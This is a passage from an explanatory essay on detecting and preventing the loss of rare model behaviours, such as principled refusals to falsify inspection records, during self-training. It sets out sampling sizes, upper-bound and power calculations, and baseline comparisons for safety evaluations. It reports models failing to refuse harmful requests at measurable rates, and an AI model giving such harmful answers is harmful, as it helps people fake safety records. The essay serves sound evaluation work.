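None of these remedies reliably preserves refusals, so a developer also needs to check whether a refusal has become rarer. An average over ordinary prompts would barely change if the model stopped refusing a rare kind of request, so the test has to consist of requests of that kind, such as many different requests to record inspections that never happened.

Each request also needs repeated sampling. If a model fails to refuse a request 5% of the time, a single sample will miss the problem 95% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 samples for each prompt and found that estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples and stabilised only after a moderate number.

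The labels should also distinguish between kinds of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collected 9,000 answers from each model and counted each kind separately. GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open models, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. A single failure rate would hide this difference. For a principled refusal, the developer should also record whether the model gives its reason.

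A behaviour that never appears in a test may still exist. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

A behaviour that never appears in 300 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 1%. This applies to refusal if the model never refused in the test, and to compliance if it always refused.

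Detecting rarer behaviours takes much larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with a harmful answer rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on a 520-prompt benchmark 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred samples of one request can be independent trials of how the model handles that request, but they reveal little about others. If a test instead has 30 requests with ten samples each, answers to the same request will tend to agree. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

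1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of samples per request and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, so the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. A higher correlation would raise it further. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation where it matters.

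The developer has to compare the new model with an earlier version, because a refusal rate of 2% is a loss only if the rate used to be higher. Both versions need the same requests, sampling settings and hidden instructions. According to Kaur, a test needs about 3,700 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Larger changes need far fewer requests. The same formula gives about 155 per version for a fall in refusals from 20% to 10%, and about 35 for a fall from 20% to 2%.

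Developers who compare each version of a model only with the previous one can miss a gradual loss, such as one that builds up through repeated self-distillation. Comparing every version with the same early baseline would reveal the loss.

### Protecting rare faults too

The main objection to protecting minority behaviours is that the same measures also protect rare faults. Retained data that keeps a principled refusal at 2% will do the same for a dangerous mistake that started at 20%. In TTRL-Guard, any wrong answer with a quarter of the votes can earn the minority reward, and accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues gave that reward too much weight. Where the majority is usually right, as on easy mathematics problems, most losing answers are errors, so protecting all of them would do more harm than good.

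No vote threshold can separate a principled refusal from an equally common mistake, so someone has to decide what to keep on grounds other than frequency. In mathematics, a proof or a calculation can show which answer is right. For the inspection log, the grounds might be the plant's safety code and a record of which tests took place. The developer could then train on the refusal even if it lost every vote, and leave out an equally rare mistake.

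Writing a rule makes the decision explicit, but the people who write it may be wrong, and they can protect only behaviours they have thought of or noticed in the samples. For other behaviours, a developer can store the losing answers without training on them. This doesn't keep a behaviour in the new model, but it leaves examples to train on if someone later decides the behaviour was worth keeping.
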